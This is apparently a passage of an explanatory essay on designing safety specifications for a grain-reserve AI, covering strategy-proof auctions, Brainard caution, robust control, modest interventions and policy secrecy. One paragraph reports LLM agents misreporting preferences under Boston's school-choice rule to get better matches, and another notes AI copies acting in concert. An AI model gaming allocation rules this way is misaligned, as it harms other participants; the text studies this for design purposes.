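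### Do people see that honesty is safe?

People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a matching task like the strategy-proof system that assigns American doctors to hospitals. Although the students had just been through the real system, 23 per cent misreported their preferences.

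Real applications contain similar mistakes. Israel's psychology graduate programmes use a form of deferred acceptance that lets applicants rank funded and unfunded places on the same programme separately. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher, in effect asking not to receive money. According to an earlier working paper on the same system, *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, the organizers had stressed in many ways that applicants could safely rank places honestly.

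Li's explanation, in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), is that bidders in a second-price auction can see that honesty is best only by comparing their options separately for each possible rival bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 may notice that bidding 11 could win at a price of 8, while bidding 10 could lose. The comparison is misleading because the two results come from different rival bids, but many people don't see this.

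Li calls a rule *obviously* strategy-proof if nobody needs such reasoning. When an honest and a dishonest strategy first differ, the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of dishonesty. An auction with a rising price meets this condition. If the item is worth 10 to a bidder, quitting while the price is below 10 earns nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at 10 cannot lose money.

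Li tested the idea on students at Ohio State University. Some groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and others in rising-price auctions. In another game, players with different priorities divided four cash prizes. They either submitted ranked lists in advance or took turns choosing from what was left. If everyone played honestly, both versions would give the same result.

| Measure of error | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
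|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games without the honest result, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Prize games without the honest result, one round with higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

These differences are large, since an honest winner could expect to make only about $4 from an auction. But Li's explanation may be incomplete. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a later experiment in which bidders improved when they saw the rising price and learned when rivals quit. Letting them decide step by step, the feature that matters in Li's theory, had no significant further effect.

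Requiring obvious strategy-proofness also limits what a rule can achieve. No obviously strategy-proof rule can reproduce top trading cycles with three or more people. If a seller has several items that can substitute for one another and bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof rule that achieves at least half of the best possible average welfare, though that may not be enough.

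Telling people that a rule is strategy-proof may not convince them, and they have some reason for doubt. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that when Google began selling ads by auction, it wrongly claimed that advertisers did best to bid their true value.

### When AI agents take part

Traders may let AI agents bid for them, and agents make different mistakes from people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people mostly erred by bidding too much in second-price auctions. Most of the language models tested in the paper erred by bidding too little. Like people, the models did better when the price rose during the auction. One reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly its value in sealed-bid auctions.

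To study how models go wrong, Zhu and colleagues gave four older models values between $0 and $49. The models bid too low by an average of $0.50 to $5.30, and their written plans often followed the logic of a first-price auction. More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid almost exactly their true values. But when the researchers reworded the same rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, while GPT-5 was unaffected. Sonnet 5 often calculated the bid that would be right in a first-price auction.

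The choice of language model can matter as much as the rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one small model made an honest winning bid in all 30 auctions, while another did so in only one of 30. If most grain traders used agents built on the same model, one confusing sentence in the auction rules could mislead all those agents at once.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching markets. Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported their true preferences 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people in a similar experiment. Under top trading cycles, which is harder to follow, Gemini's rate was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Under Boston's old rule, the agents often misreported their preferences, and when they did, they frequently got a better match. The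 agents knew everyone's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible. Even so, many families who now overlook this loophole may start to exploit it once they have AI agents to advise them.

### What strategy-proofness leaves open

Under a strategy-proof rule, no one can gain by misreporting alone, but people may still gain by colluding. Suppose three bidders value an item at 12, 10 and 3. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays the second-highest bid, 10. If the first bribes the second to bid nothing, the price falls to 3, and the two can share the 7 saved.

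False identities can also defeat a strategy-proof rule. In the standard extension of the second-price auction to several items, each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Suppose one company would pay 10 for two warehouses but nothing for one alone, and a rival values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, the rival loses. But the rival could pose as two bidders, each offering 10 for one warehouse, and both would win. If one of them had stayed away, the remaining bidders could have gained at most 10, which is what the other fake bidder already claims to gain. Each fake bidder therefore seems to cause no loss, so the rival gets both warehouses free.

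People can refuse to take part. Suppose every bidder must pay an entry fee of 5. A bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 gains 3 in the auction but loses 2 overall. Bidding honestly is still best, but the decision to enter again depends on what the bidder believes about the rivals.

The theory also takes people's preferences and circumstances as given, although they may change before the mechanism starts. Boston gave children who lived near a school priority for half of its seats, so a family could improve its chances by moving closer before applying. In the grain auction, traders might stop storing grain at their own expense once they learn that the AI pays for storage. The total stock could then barely rise even if every trader reported their costs honestly. The AI had the same problem with its first reserve, and making the auction strategy-proof does not solve it.

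Li's theory assumes that the mechanism covers all dealings between participants. For instance, nobody can pay a rival or damage their property after the auction. The assumption also fails when the mechanism is repeated. A trader whose cost is 10 may ask for more this year, fearing that the AI would otherwise learn the cost and offer no more than 10 next year.

### What a safety specification could borrow

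A specification could require every auction or allocation rule the AI uses to be strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by lying. The verifier can check this from the rule, without data about people. For a sealed auction with three bidders and whole-number values and bids from 0 to 49, it would need to compare honest bidding with every alternative bid in about 6 million cases, which a computer can do easily. Reading the rule wouldn't help participants game it, whereas the Kenyans learned to game a scoring formula that had been disclosed to them.

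The limit on harm should not depend on people being honest, because many are not. The grain AI could use an auction to find the cheapest storage but count towards the reserve only the grain that inspectors find in sealed warehouses. A trader who misreports their costs might then make the reserve more expensive, but could not make the AI overcount the grain.

Rules that are obviously strategy-proof have a further advantage for an AI whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Li proves that they are exactly the rules an organizer can carry out using only promises that each participant can check from their own experience. In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest organizer could invent a bid just below the winner's to raise the price, and the winner could not tell. In a rising-price auction, a bidder needs to trust only that they can quit at any time and will pay no more than the price on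 the screen.

The specification could also forbid the AI from using one year's bids to set the next year's terms. The verifier could prove that the AI obeys this rule, but the rule would lead traders to bid honestly only if they believed the operators were running the verified version.

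## How strongly should an AI act when it is unsure how people will react?

Strategy-proof rules make bids easier to predict, but much of what the grain AI does, such as selling from the reserve or adding to it, is not an auction. Its designers will have only a rough idea of how traders will respond to these actions. Common sense suggests that the AI should do a little less than its best estimate calls for. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Fed, compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is uncertain (quoted by the Banque de France). The economist William Brainard made the argument for this approach in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967).

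### Brainard's rule

Suppose grain costs $10 a tonne more than the government's target price, and the AI can sell from the reserve to bring the price down. Selling u units lowers the price by ku dollars. The modellers' best estimate of k is 1, so selling 10 units would close the gap on average. But traders sometimes sell alongside the AI and sometimes buy up what it sells, so k has a standard deviation of 0.5.

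Brainard measured the loss from missing a target by the square of the miss. If g is the gap, k̄ is the average value of k and σ is its standard deviation, the expected loss is

(g − k̄u)² + σ²u².

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance of the result, which grows as the AI sells more because every extra unit has an uncertain effect. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action:

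u = k̄g/(k̄² + σ²).

In the example this is 10/1.25, or 8 units.

| Units sold | Average gap left | Squared average gap | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | $5 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 8 | $2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | $0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Going from 8 units to 10 removes 4 points of loss by closing the last $2 of the average gap, but it adds 9 points of variance.

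Only doubt about k justifies the smaller sale. The AI may also be unsure what other shocks will move the price, but if they are unrelated to k, they add the same amount to every row of the table and 8 units is still best. In October 2025, when a government shutdown had interrupted official US statistics, Powell said that a driver in fog slows down. Brainard's argument doesn't support that comparison, because the missing statistics described the state of the economy, not the effect of interest rates. A central bank may still have good reason to wait if the figures will arrive soon.

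The rule can even call for more action if k is correlated with the other shocks. Suppose those shocks have a standard deviation of $10, and the AI's sales tend to work best when the price has jumped unexpectedly. With a correlation of 0.5, the best sale is 10 units again, and with a higher correlation it is more than 10. Barlevy notes in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that Brainard was careful to limit the advice to certain kinds of uncertainty, though people sometimes cite it as a general rule.

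Brainard also assumed that the policymaker knows the mean and variance of k, but modellers cannot estimate these from data for an untried policy. He further assumed that the uncertainty about k does not depend on the size of the action. Reflexivity can also make this false, because traders might ignore small sales but study large ones and react in ways that are hard to foresee. If σ were a tenth of u, for example, the best sale would be about 5.9 units. People's reactions don't make the squared loss wrong, because it describes what the government wants.

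### When people expect caution

Brainard's rule takes the gap as given, but the gap may depend on how people expect the AI to behave. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows how this can defeat a cautious central bank. The same argument works for the grain AI if traders who expect the price to exceed its target hold grain back to sell later, and this raises the current price by a dollar for each dollar of expected excess.

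Traders who know Brainard's rule expect the AI to leave $2 of the $10 gap, so they hold grain back and the gap grows to $12. Under the rule, the AI would now sell 9.6 units and leave $2.40, so traders hold back a little more. This continues until the gap reaches $12.50. The AI then sells 10 units, the same amount it would have sold if it had ignored the uncertainty, and the price is still $2.50 too high on average.

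An AI that could commit to closing the whole gap would also sell 10 units. Traders would expect the price to return to its target, so the gap would stay at $10 and the sale would close it on average. The cautious AI takes the same risk but gets a worse result.

This applies only to problems that people expect. If a shock surprises the traders, they have no time to plan for the AI's caution, and Dupraz and colleagues find that Brainard's smaller response is still best. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does. A government could instead write the commitment into the AI's policy. That may be easier than binding a committee whose members change, but traders would have to believe the commitment.

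The grain example assumes that expectations feed fully into prices. If only half of the expected excess fed into prices, the AI would sell 8.9 units and miss by $2.20. The Banque de France notes that the model is too simplified to estimate how much worse a real central bank does by being cautious.

Central bankers have become warier of caution when it could affect people's expectations. Draghi said in 2019 that in a dark room you move with tiny steps. But the ECB's strategy statement of June 2025 calls for forceful or persistent action when inflation is far from its target for a long time, so that people do not come to expect it to stay there. A central bank that says less about future policy, as the Fed has done under Kevin Warsh since June 2026, may still fall into the trap, because investors can learn how cautious it is from its past decisions.

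### Preparing for the worst model

If nobody can put probabilities on k, the AI cannot calculate an expected loss. *Robust control*, a method economists adapted from engineering, instead selects the policy whose worst result is least bad. *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes a decision-maker who has one reference model but doubts that it is exactly right, and so considers a set of models near it. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who picks whichever model in the set makes the chosen policy perform worst.

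In this version, the opponent adds a distortion w to the shocks in the reference model. The distortion can change between periods and depend on what has happened so far. The opponent can be limited by a cap on the total squared distortion or by a penalty of θ for each unit of w². A low θ allows larger distortions, which has much the same effect as a larger set of models.

A one-period example shows how θ works. Suppose the AI knows that k is 1 but also wants to save grain, so that its loss is the squared gap plus the squared sale. The AI chooses u to make the following expression as small as possible, and the opponent chooses w to make it as large as possible:

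(10 + w − u)² + u² − θw².

| Price of distortion θ | Opponent's addition to the gap | Units the AI sells |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | $0 | 5 |
| 5 | $1.11 | 5.6 |
| 2 | $3.33 | 6.7 |
| 1.25 | $6.67 | 8.3 |

With a very high θ, the AI relies on its reference model and sells 5 units. As θ falls, it prepares for a larger gap and sells more. If θ is below 1, the opponent can increase the loss without limit whatever the AI does, so the method no longer gives a useful answer.

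Barlevy illustrates the worst-case approach with a hiker who is one mile from a straight road but has forgotten in which direction. Walking a mile and then all the way round a circle is sure to reach the road within 7.28 miles, and the best worst-case path needs at most 6.40. A hiker who thought every direction equally likely would choose a different path that is shorter on average. That hiker would assign the same probabilities whichever path they chose, whereas under Murphy's law the road would always be in the last place they looked. A real road's position doesn't depend on the hiker's path, but speculators who profit from an AI's mistakes might adapt to its actions in this way.

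Someone using this method must still decide how large the set of models should be. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would pick the wrong model of two. There is little reason to prepare for a model that a test could easily distinguish from the reference model. The economist Kasa similarly limits the opponent to models that could plausibly have generated the observed data.

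This is sensible for a disturbance that has occurred many times, but not for a reaction that has never had the opportunity to occur. Records from before the AI fit many response functions equally well, so a test could not choose between them better than chance. The modellers therefore have to judge how strongly traders might react.

### Does robust policy do more or less?

Many of the first economists to apply robust control to interest rates found that it called for stronger action. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, studied a central bank that wants steady inflation and output but also dislikes large swings in its interest rate, so it leaves part of each shock uncorrected. The bank is unsure how strongly spending responds to interest rates and prices respond to spending. In the worst case both responses are strong, so the uncorrected part does more damage.

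The robust rule raises the interest rate by 8.3 points for each extra point of inflation, compared with 2.2 points under the standard rule. It cuts the loss in the worst case from 3.30 to 3.02 but raises the loss in the reference model from 2.28 to 2.46. Giannoni calls a policymaker who follows the robust rule even more cautious than Brainard's, although this policymaker acts more forcefully.

Uncertainty about how long shocks last can have the same effect. Suppose a fraction ρ of each month's price shock remains the next month, and the AI offsets a fixed fraction of last month's shock. If ρ were known to be 0.7, the best fraction to offset would be 0.7. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the fraction with the best worst case is about 0.77. It is higher because long-lasting shocks build on one another, so underreacting to them does more harm than overreacting to brief ones.

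An AI that considered 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely and minimized its average loss would offset even more, about 0.82, so the worst-case method isn't what makes the response stronger here. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) likewise found that uncertainty about the persistence of inflation can justify a more aggressive policy, while uncertainty about other parameters weakens the response.

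Barlevy applies robust control to Brainard's problem and finds that it can lead to doing less, or nothing. If k is certainly positive, the sale that minimizes the largest possible miss is the gap divided by the midpoint of the possible values of k. With k between 0.5 and 2.5 and a gap of $10, the AI sells 6.7 units, which makes the largest possible undershoot and overshoot equal. With k between 0.5 and 1.5, it sells 10 units, the same amount it would sell if it knew that k was 1.

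The recommendation changes abruptly if k might be negative. Traders could make k negative by hoarding if they took a sale as a sign that the AI expected a bad harvest. If k lies between 0.1 and 2.1, the AI should sell 9.1 units, but if it lies between −0.1 and 2.1, the AI should sell nothing. It would be unwise to let a nation's grain policy depend on such a small difference in an assumption, especially one that nobody can check in advance.

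Using one estimated model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that policy rules that protected against uncertainty of an unspecifiable kind were more aggressive than the standard rule, while rules that protected against errors in the model's dynamics were less aggressive. Telling an AI to be robust therefore doesn't specify whether it should act more strongly or less.

### A safety limit instead of a squared loss

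The grain AI's safety specification sets a maximum risk of shortage, rather than a target to get as close to as possible. In the grain-reserve example, this means that public and private stocks must total at least 50 units. If traders start with 20 units and cut their stocks by b units for each unit of public reserve, each unit of reserve adds only 1 − b units to the total, so the government needs a reserve of 30/(1 − b) units.

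The next table compares this reserve with the one Brainard's rule would give if the aim were to minimize the squared distance from a total of 50. The best guess for b is always 0.2, and the calculation for Brainard's rule assumes that all values in the range are equally likely.

| What the modellers know about b | Reserve under Brainard's rule | Reserve that is safe for every b in the range |
|---|---|---|
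| Exactly 0.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | 36.7 | 50 |

As the modellers become less certain, Brainard's reserve shrinks slightly and the safe reserve grows by a third. At 50 units, the safe reserve equals the worst-case reserve, which can be calculated without estimating b.

Brainard's rule gives a smaller reserve because a squared loss treats 5 units too many as just as bad as 5 too few, whereas a safety limit counts only the shortfall. With Brainard's 36.7 units, the total would fall short of 50 for just over half of the values that b might take. If b were 0.4, the total would be 42 and the yearly risk of shortage about 3 per cent, three times the limit. Demertzis and Viegi (2009) make the related point that central banks seldom achieve their objectives if they act with Brainard's caution. A small miss may be acceptable for an inflation target,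 but a government that has promised to keep a risk below 1 per cent breaks that promise if the risk is 3 per cent.

With the larger reserve, if traders did not react at all, the total would be 70 units, and taxpayers would be paying to store 20 more than they needed. A specification that ignores this cost will always favour the larger reserve, so the government has to decide how much it is willing to pay for certainty.

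A safety limit can also require less action, when the action itself is the danger. Suppose a fall of more than $15 in the grain price would bankrupt the traders who store most of the country's grain. The AI can safely sell 10 units if k is at most 1.5, but only 6 if k might be as high as 2.5. Doing nothing is safe for the traders here, whereas in the case of the reserve it leaves a yearly risk of shortage of over 10 per cent.

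The instruction "act cautiously" is usable only once the designers have said which outcomes count as harm and what happens if the AI does nothing. Blocking every action the AI cannot prove safe already involves an assumption about what happens if it does nothing.

Sometimes acting too weakly and acting too strongly are both dangerous. Suppose the price must also fall by at least $5 so that poor households can afford bread. If k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a sale of exactly 10 units meets both limits for every value of k. If k could be from 0.4 to 1.6, the AI would have to sell at least 12.5 units to protect the households and at most 9.4 to protect the traders. The verifier would have to reject every possible sale, and also selling nothing. The designers would need to narrow the range of k or give the AI another instrument, such as bread vouchers for poor households, so that it no longer had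 to protect both groups through one price.

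## Does acting on a small scale keep the model accurate?

An AI that has almost no effect on prices gives people little reason to react, so a model fitted to their past behaviour should stay roughly true. Designers could keep the AI's effect that small by giving it very little grain to manage. They could also let it manage a lot of grain but take only the kinds of action people are used to. For example, the Federal Reserve is enormous, but investors learn little about its policy from an ordinary change in its interest rate.

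### Actions that people are used to

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, work out when a central bank's action is ordinary enough for a standard statistical model to forecast its effects. In their theory, people cannot see whether the bank is following a low-growth or a high-growth policy, so they use Bayes' rule to judge from how fast the money supply grows. An unexpected change in that growth has a direct effect, which the statistical model can forecast. It may also convince people that the policy has changed, and then they behave differently, as Lucas warned. A *modest intervention* is too small or too ordinary to change their beliefs in this way.

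The test compares the direct effect of a series of surprises with the effects that surprises normally have. Let ε₁ to ε_K be the surprises over K months, measured in standard deviations of past surprises. Let C₁ to C_K be the effect of a one-unit surprise in each month on, say, output at the end of the period. The statistic is

η = (C₁ε₁ + … + C_Kε_K) / √(C₁² + … + C_K²).

An intervention is modest if η is well within the range from −2 to 2, because the usual policy often produces effects of that size.

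Suppose officials sell grain by a known rule, but their monthly sales typically differ from it by 1 unit, and every unit sold has the same lasting effect. Over 48 months these differences largely cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of √48, or 6.9 units. An AI that sold an extra two-thirds of a unit every month would sell 32 extra units over the same period, so η would be 32/6.9, or 4.6. No single month would look odd, but traders would eventually conclude that the rule had changed.

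Leeper and Zha simulated this with two very different policies, one in which money grew by 3 per cent a year and the other by 13 per cent. The table shows the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the normal direct effect.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect (η) | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| ⅓ of a standard deviation for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
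| 8 standard deviations for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

In the first case, people's confidence that the bank still had its low-growth policy fell from 98 to 4 per cent, and their reaction cancelled the whole direct effect on output. In the third case, which involved the same total amount of money, people quickly changed their minds but changed them back when the surprises stopped. A small push in the same direction every month can therefore reduce a model's accuracy more than a large, brief one.

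### Interest rates that passed the test

Leeper and Zha then applied the test to choices the Federal Reserve had faced, using a statistical model of the American economy.

| Policy | η for output | η for prices |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter policy from October 1990 to January 1991 | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| The actual rate rises from February to May 1994 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| A rate frozen at 8.2% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 |

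The first two pass, but freezing the rate fails badly because the Fed would have had to depart further and further from its usual behaviour as the economy changed.

Modest policies could still have large effects. The tighter policy of 1990 would have raised the rate to 8.95 per cent, whereas the Fed let it fall to 6.91 per cent by January. According to the model, tightening would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 per cent, and the chance of keeping inflation below 5.5 per cent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 per cent. The Fed did not follow this policy, so nobody can check these forecasts directly.

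The test also helps to explain the forward guidance puzzle, in which standard models greatly overstate the effects of promises about interest rates. *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) cites a calculation in which a promise to hold rates 4 points lower for two years immediately raises annual inflation by about 50 per cent. Harrison used a model estimated on American data from 1984 to 2008 to simulate a milder promise by the Fed, at the start of 2009, to hold its rate at 0.125 per cent for two years. Simulated inflation rose by about 4 percentage points and output by as much as 6 per cent.

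Under the Fed's usual policy, the probability of such large effects was practically zero. People who heard the promise would have had good reason to think the Fed had a new policy, but the model assumed they never would. A cut of a quarter of a point for one year passed the test easily. Harrison also used a computer to find the interest rate path closest to the two-year promise that would still just pass. Its predicted effects were much smaller, but it was no longer the same promise, because the rate started to rise before the two years were over.

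An action can fail the test even when the forecast is right. When Leeper and Zha made their two policies about as similar as those in American history, 48 months of extra money growth still gave an η of 3.3 for output but hardly changed people's beliefs. The opposite mistake is more worrying for a new AI. Leeper and Zha warn that if people are not already confident about which policy they are living under, an action can pass the test and still change their beliefs substantially. Traders are likely to lack that confidence during an AI's first months. If the government has never held a reserve, there are also no past surprises to compare the AI's actions with.

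### How much can one platform change?

Performative power measures a firm's influence as the largest average change it can cause in its users' data, regardless of what people are used to. Hardt and colleagues show that good alternatives limit this power, because users will go to trouble for a service only if it is better than their other options. In one of their models, two competing firms that offer the same service have no performative power.

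In *An engine not a camera: Measuring performative power of online search* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured how far a search engine can redirect its users. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results, and recorded 45,625 usable clicks over five months, nearly all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages with shopping boxes, the boxes, advertisements and a move down one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

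Swapping two links barely changes a page, but it has a large effect because so many people rely on the order. Limiting how much an AI may change its outputs therefore doesn't limit its power. Whichever result came first also tended to get the most clicks, so a search engine that used clicks to evaluate its ranking could have confirmed any of the rankings tested.

### A quarter of the trade, half the effect

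Making a trade smaller reduces its effect on the price by less than one might expect. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every trading account in all the frequently traded shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They found that

price change = c × √(order size / day's trading volume),

where the price change is a fraction of the share's typical daily movement and c averages about 0.84. An order for 4 per cent of a day's trading moves the price by about 17 per cent of a typical day's movement. An order a quarter as large still moves it by 8 per cent. To reduce the effect to a tenth, a trader has to cut the order to a hundredth, though for very small orders the effect should be closer to proportional.

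*The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, finds the same pattern in the smaller orders into which traders split large ones. It treats this as evidence that the law comes from the mechanics of trading. If so, modellers can include the law as a direct effect of the AI's actions, but they would have to measure it again for grain.

Small orders from different traders also add up. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) examined 7.7 million orders from institutional investors in American shares. Prices depended on the net total of the day's orders, regardless of how many investors placed them. By their formula, ten funds that each buy 0.1 per cent of a day's volume move the price as much as one fund that buys 1 per cent. According to *Order flow and price formation* (2021), funds probably buy or sell together mainly because they use similar strategies.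 Because trading is anonymous, the rest of the market cannot tell the funds' orders apart.

### Ten small reserves

In the grain-reserve example, traders hold 20 − g/3 units when the total public reserve is g. A model fitted to data from the years before the AI predicts that they hold 20 units.

| Operators | Reserve held by each | Traders' stock | Total | Error in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
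| 1 | 3 | 19 | 22 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

A single reserve of 3 units leaves the model nearly right, but ten such reserves cause the same reaction as one reserve of 30. Each of the ten operators could test its influence by closing its reserve for a while, and would correctly find that the traders' stock rose by only 1 unit. All ten could therefore report that they were too small to matter, although together they had halved the traders' stock.

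Hardt and colleagues point out that if firms collude, their performative power adds up to that of a monopoly. But copies of one AI that read the same harvest report could act together without any agreement between their operators, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

### When a small action has a large effect

Success in a small trial may not carry over to the whole country. Hardt and colleagues have to assume that what one viewer sees does not influence another in order to extend measurements from one viewer to a whole population. The equivalent assumption fails in grain markets. If a pilot reserve in one district runs low, traders can bring in grain from neighbouring districts, so even a badly run pilot may never cause a shortage. A national reserve that runs low in a bad year may have no outside supply to draw on.

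People may also react to what they expect the AI to become. Suppose traders see a one-in-three chance that the government will soon expand a pilot reserve from 3 units to 30. If they respond to the average reserve they expect, 12 units, by cutting their stock from 20 units to 16, the country has 19 units including the pilot's 3, one less than before the pilot began.

A small action can also matter if people are close to a threshold. Suppose 8 of the traders' 20 units are in a silo whose owner will go out of business if traders store fewer than 19.5 units in total. A reserve of 3 lowers their stock to 19, so the silo closes. If the traders cannot store that grain elsewhere, private stocks fall to about 11. The bank-run example has a similar threshold, at a forecast of 60 per cent.

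### What could a small AI still do?

An AI that took over an existing reserve could do useful work without changing the policy that traders see. It could choose which warehouse to sell from, replace ageing grain sooner and plan deliveries. If 4 per cent of a 45-unit reserve spoiled each year and the AI halved the loss, it would save 0.9 units a year. Judging by the 1990 forecasts, even ordinary decisions about when to act can do great good or harm if the institution is already powerful.

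Small steps work less well for creating a reserve where none existed. With 3 units, the yearly risk of shortage stays above 10 per cent, and the government wants it to be 1 per cent. The government could add 3 units a year and refit the model after each step, which would let modellers measure the traders' reaction before it became large. But it would take 15 years to reach the 45 units the country needs, and the risk would stay above 1 per cent until then. Traders who worked out the plan might also react to the full 45 units from the start.

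### Writing the limit into a specification

The simplest cap would limit the amount of grain the AI may hold. It should cover every system that runs on the same underlying model, because ten operators with a cap of 3 units each could hold 30 between them. If the country wanted no more than 3 units in total, a regulator could allow each operator 0.3. The regulator would need a register of operators, since no single operator's verifier could check the total.

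A second cap could limit how far the AI departs from the policy that people are used to. Leeper and Zha's *Modest Policy Interventions* (2002), an earlier version of the modesty paper, states the test as −2 < η < 2, which a verifier could check. In the example where officials' sales typically differ from their rule by 1 unit a month, the AI's extra sales over any K months would have to total less than 2√K units.

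| Period | Most it could sell beyond the rule | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 units | 2 units |
| 12 months | 6.9 units | 0.58 units |
| 48 months | 13.9 units | 0.29 units |

The AI could respond to a bad month but could not keep pushing in one direction for years. Designers could then follow Harrison's method and have the AI choose, from the policies within the cap, the one closest to what it would prefer. Harrison's test also covers several outcomes at once, which is sensible because a rise in prices might look ordinary by itself but strange if stocks were rising too.

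The verifier can prove that the AI obeys both caps, because they concern only the AI's own conduct, but not that people's reactions will be small as a result. In the pilot example, 3 public units of grain displaced 4 private ones, so the verifier can't even assume that traders will remove no more grain than the reserve adds. The government could make that reaction less likely by passing a law against expanding the reserve, provided traders expected the law to last.

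## Can an AI's policy be kept secret, and should it be?

People cannot adapt to a policy they have never heard of. If the grain AI ran its reserve in secret, traders would have no reason to cut their stocks of 20 units, so a model fitted to their past behaviour would stay true. With another 30 units in the public reserve, the yearly risk of shortage would stay at the proven 1 per cent.

Traders would learn of the reserve the first time the government released grain from it. The government has to release some whenever the shortfall exceeds the traders' 20 units. The chance of that is more than 10 per cent each year, so the reserve has less than a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. Once traders know about it, they cut their stock to 10 units and the risk rises to 4 per cent. If the government always refills the reserve to 30 units and changes nothing else, the expected risk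 in the tenth year is at least 2.8 per cent. Traders might even find out when the government first buys grain for the reserve, because it would have to buy one and a half times as much as they all hold.

### How long can a rule stay hidden?

In the 1970s the Fed gave its trading desk secret instructions for buying and selling bonds, and published them only weeks later. Goodfriend (1986), in *Monetary Mystique*, argued that the secrecy hid little, because investors could infer the Fed's intentions from the money-supply figures it released every week. In 1981 the Fed asked for comments on whether to keep releasing those figures weekly. It kept releasing them after realizing that banks would otherwise pool their own deposit figures to produce a substitute.

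Goodfriend thought the Fed could hide its response to a disturbance that lasted only a few days, for example by spreading its trades among dealers at random so that none of them could work out the total. The grain AI could hide a single purchase this way. Its rule is harder to hide, because every purchase and sale gives traders another clue to it.

Secrets also get out through people and courts. LTCM's letter to its investors leaked, and an AI's policy is a file that engineers and contractors can copy. vLex's *Long v. U.S* recounts a dispute in which an American court ordered the release of data tapes connected with tax audits. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and in 1981 Congress changed the law to protect the standards for choosing audits and the data behind them.

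Those standards have stayed secret far better than the Fed's intentions did. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, scores tax returns with a secret formula, and an IRS paper reported that high scores are associated with large corrections to the tax owed. The 1981 provision, printed in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, lets the IRS withhold its standards if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. An IRS lawyer relied on it in a message published in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019). According to the blog post *What would you do if you were a statistician* (2011), the statistician Amir Aczel tried to reconstruct the formula and published a book about it in 1995. Nobody outside the IRS can tell how close his version is to the real formula.

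A single audit reveals little about the formula, because a taxpayer sees only one return and one decision, but grain traders all see the same price, so they can all learn from one release. AI may make audit rules easier to infer too, since thousands of taxpayers could pool their returns and have a model look for the pattern. The Kenyan fraudster did something similar with a lender's rule.

Security engineers have long preferred systems that do not depend on a secret design. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can easily change it if the enemy captures it.

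By the same principle, the verifier should check the grain policy on the assumption that traders know it. The reserve would then be 45 units, as in the closed-loop model. If the operators also kept the policy secret, the total would be 65 units while the secret lasted and 50 afterwards, so exposure would not break the safety limit. But the government would pay to store 15 more units than if it relied on the secret.

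### Publishing a rule that randomises

A tax authority can publish its audit rule without letting people predict whose returns it will audit. For example, it could announce that it will audit one return in five, chosen at random.

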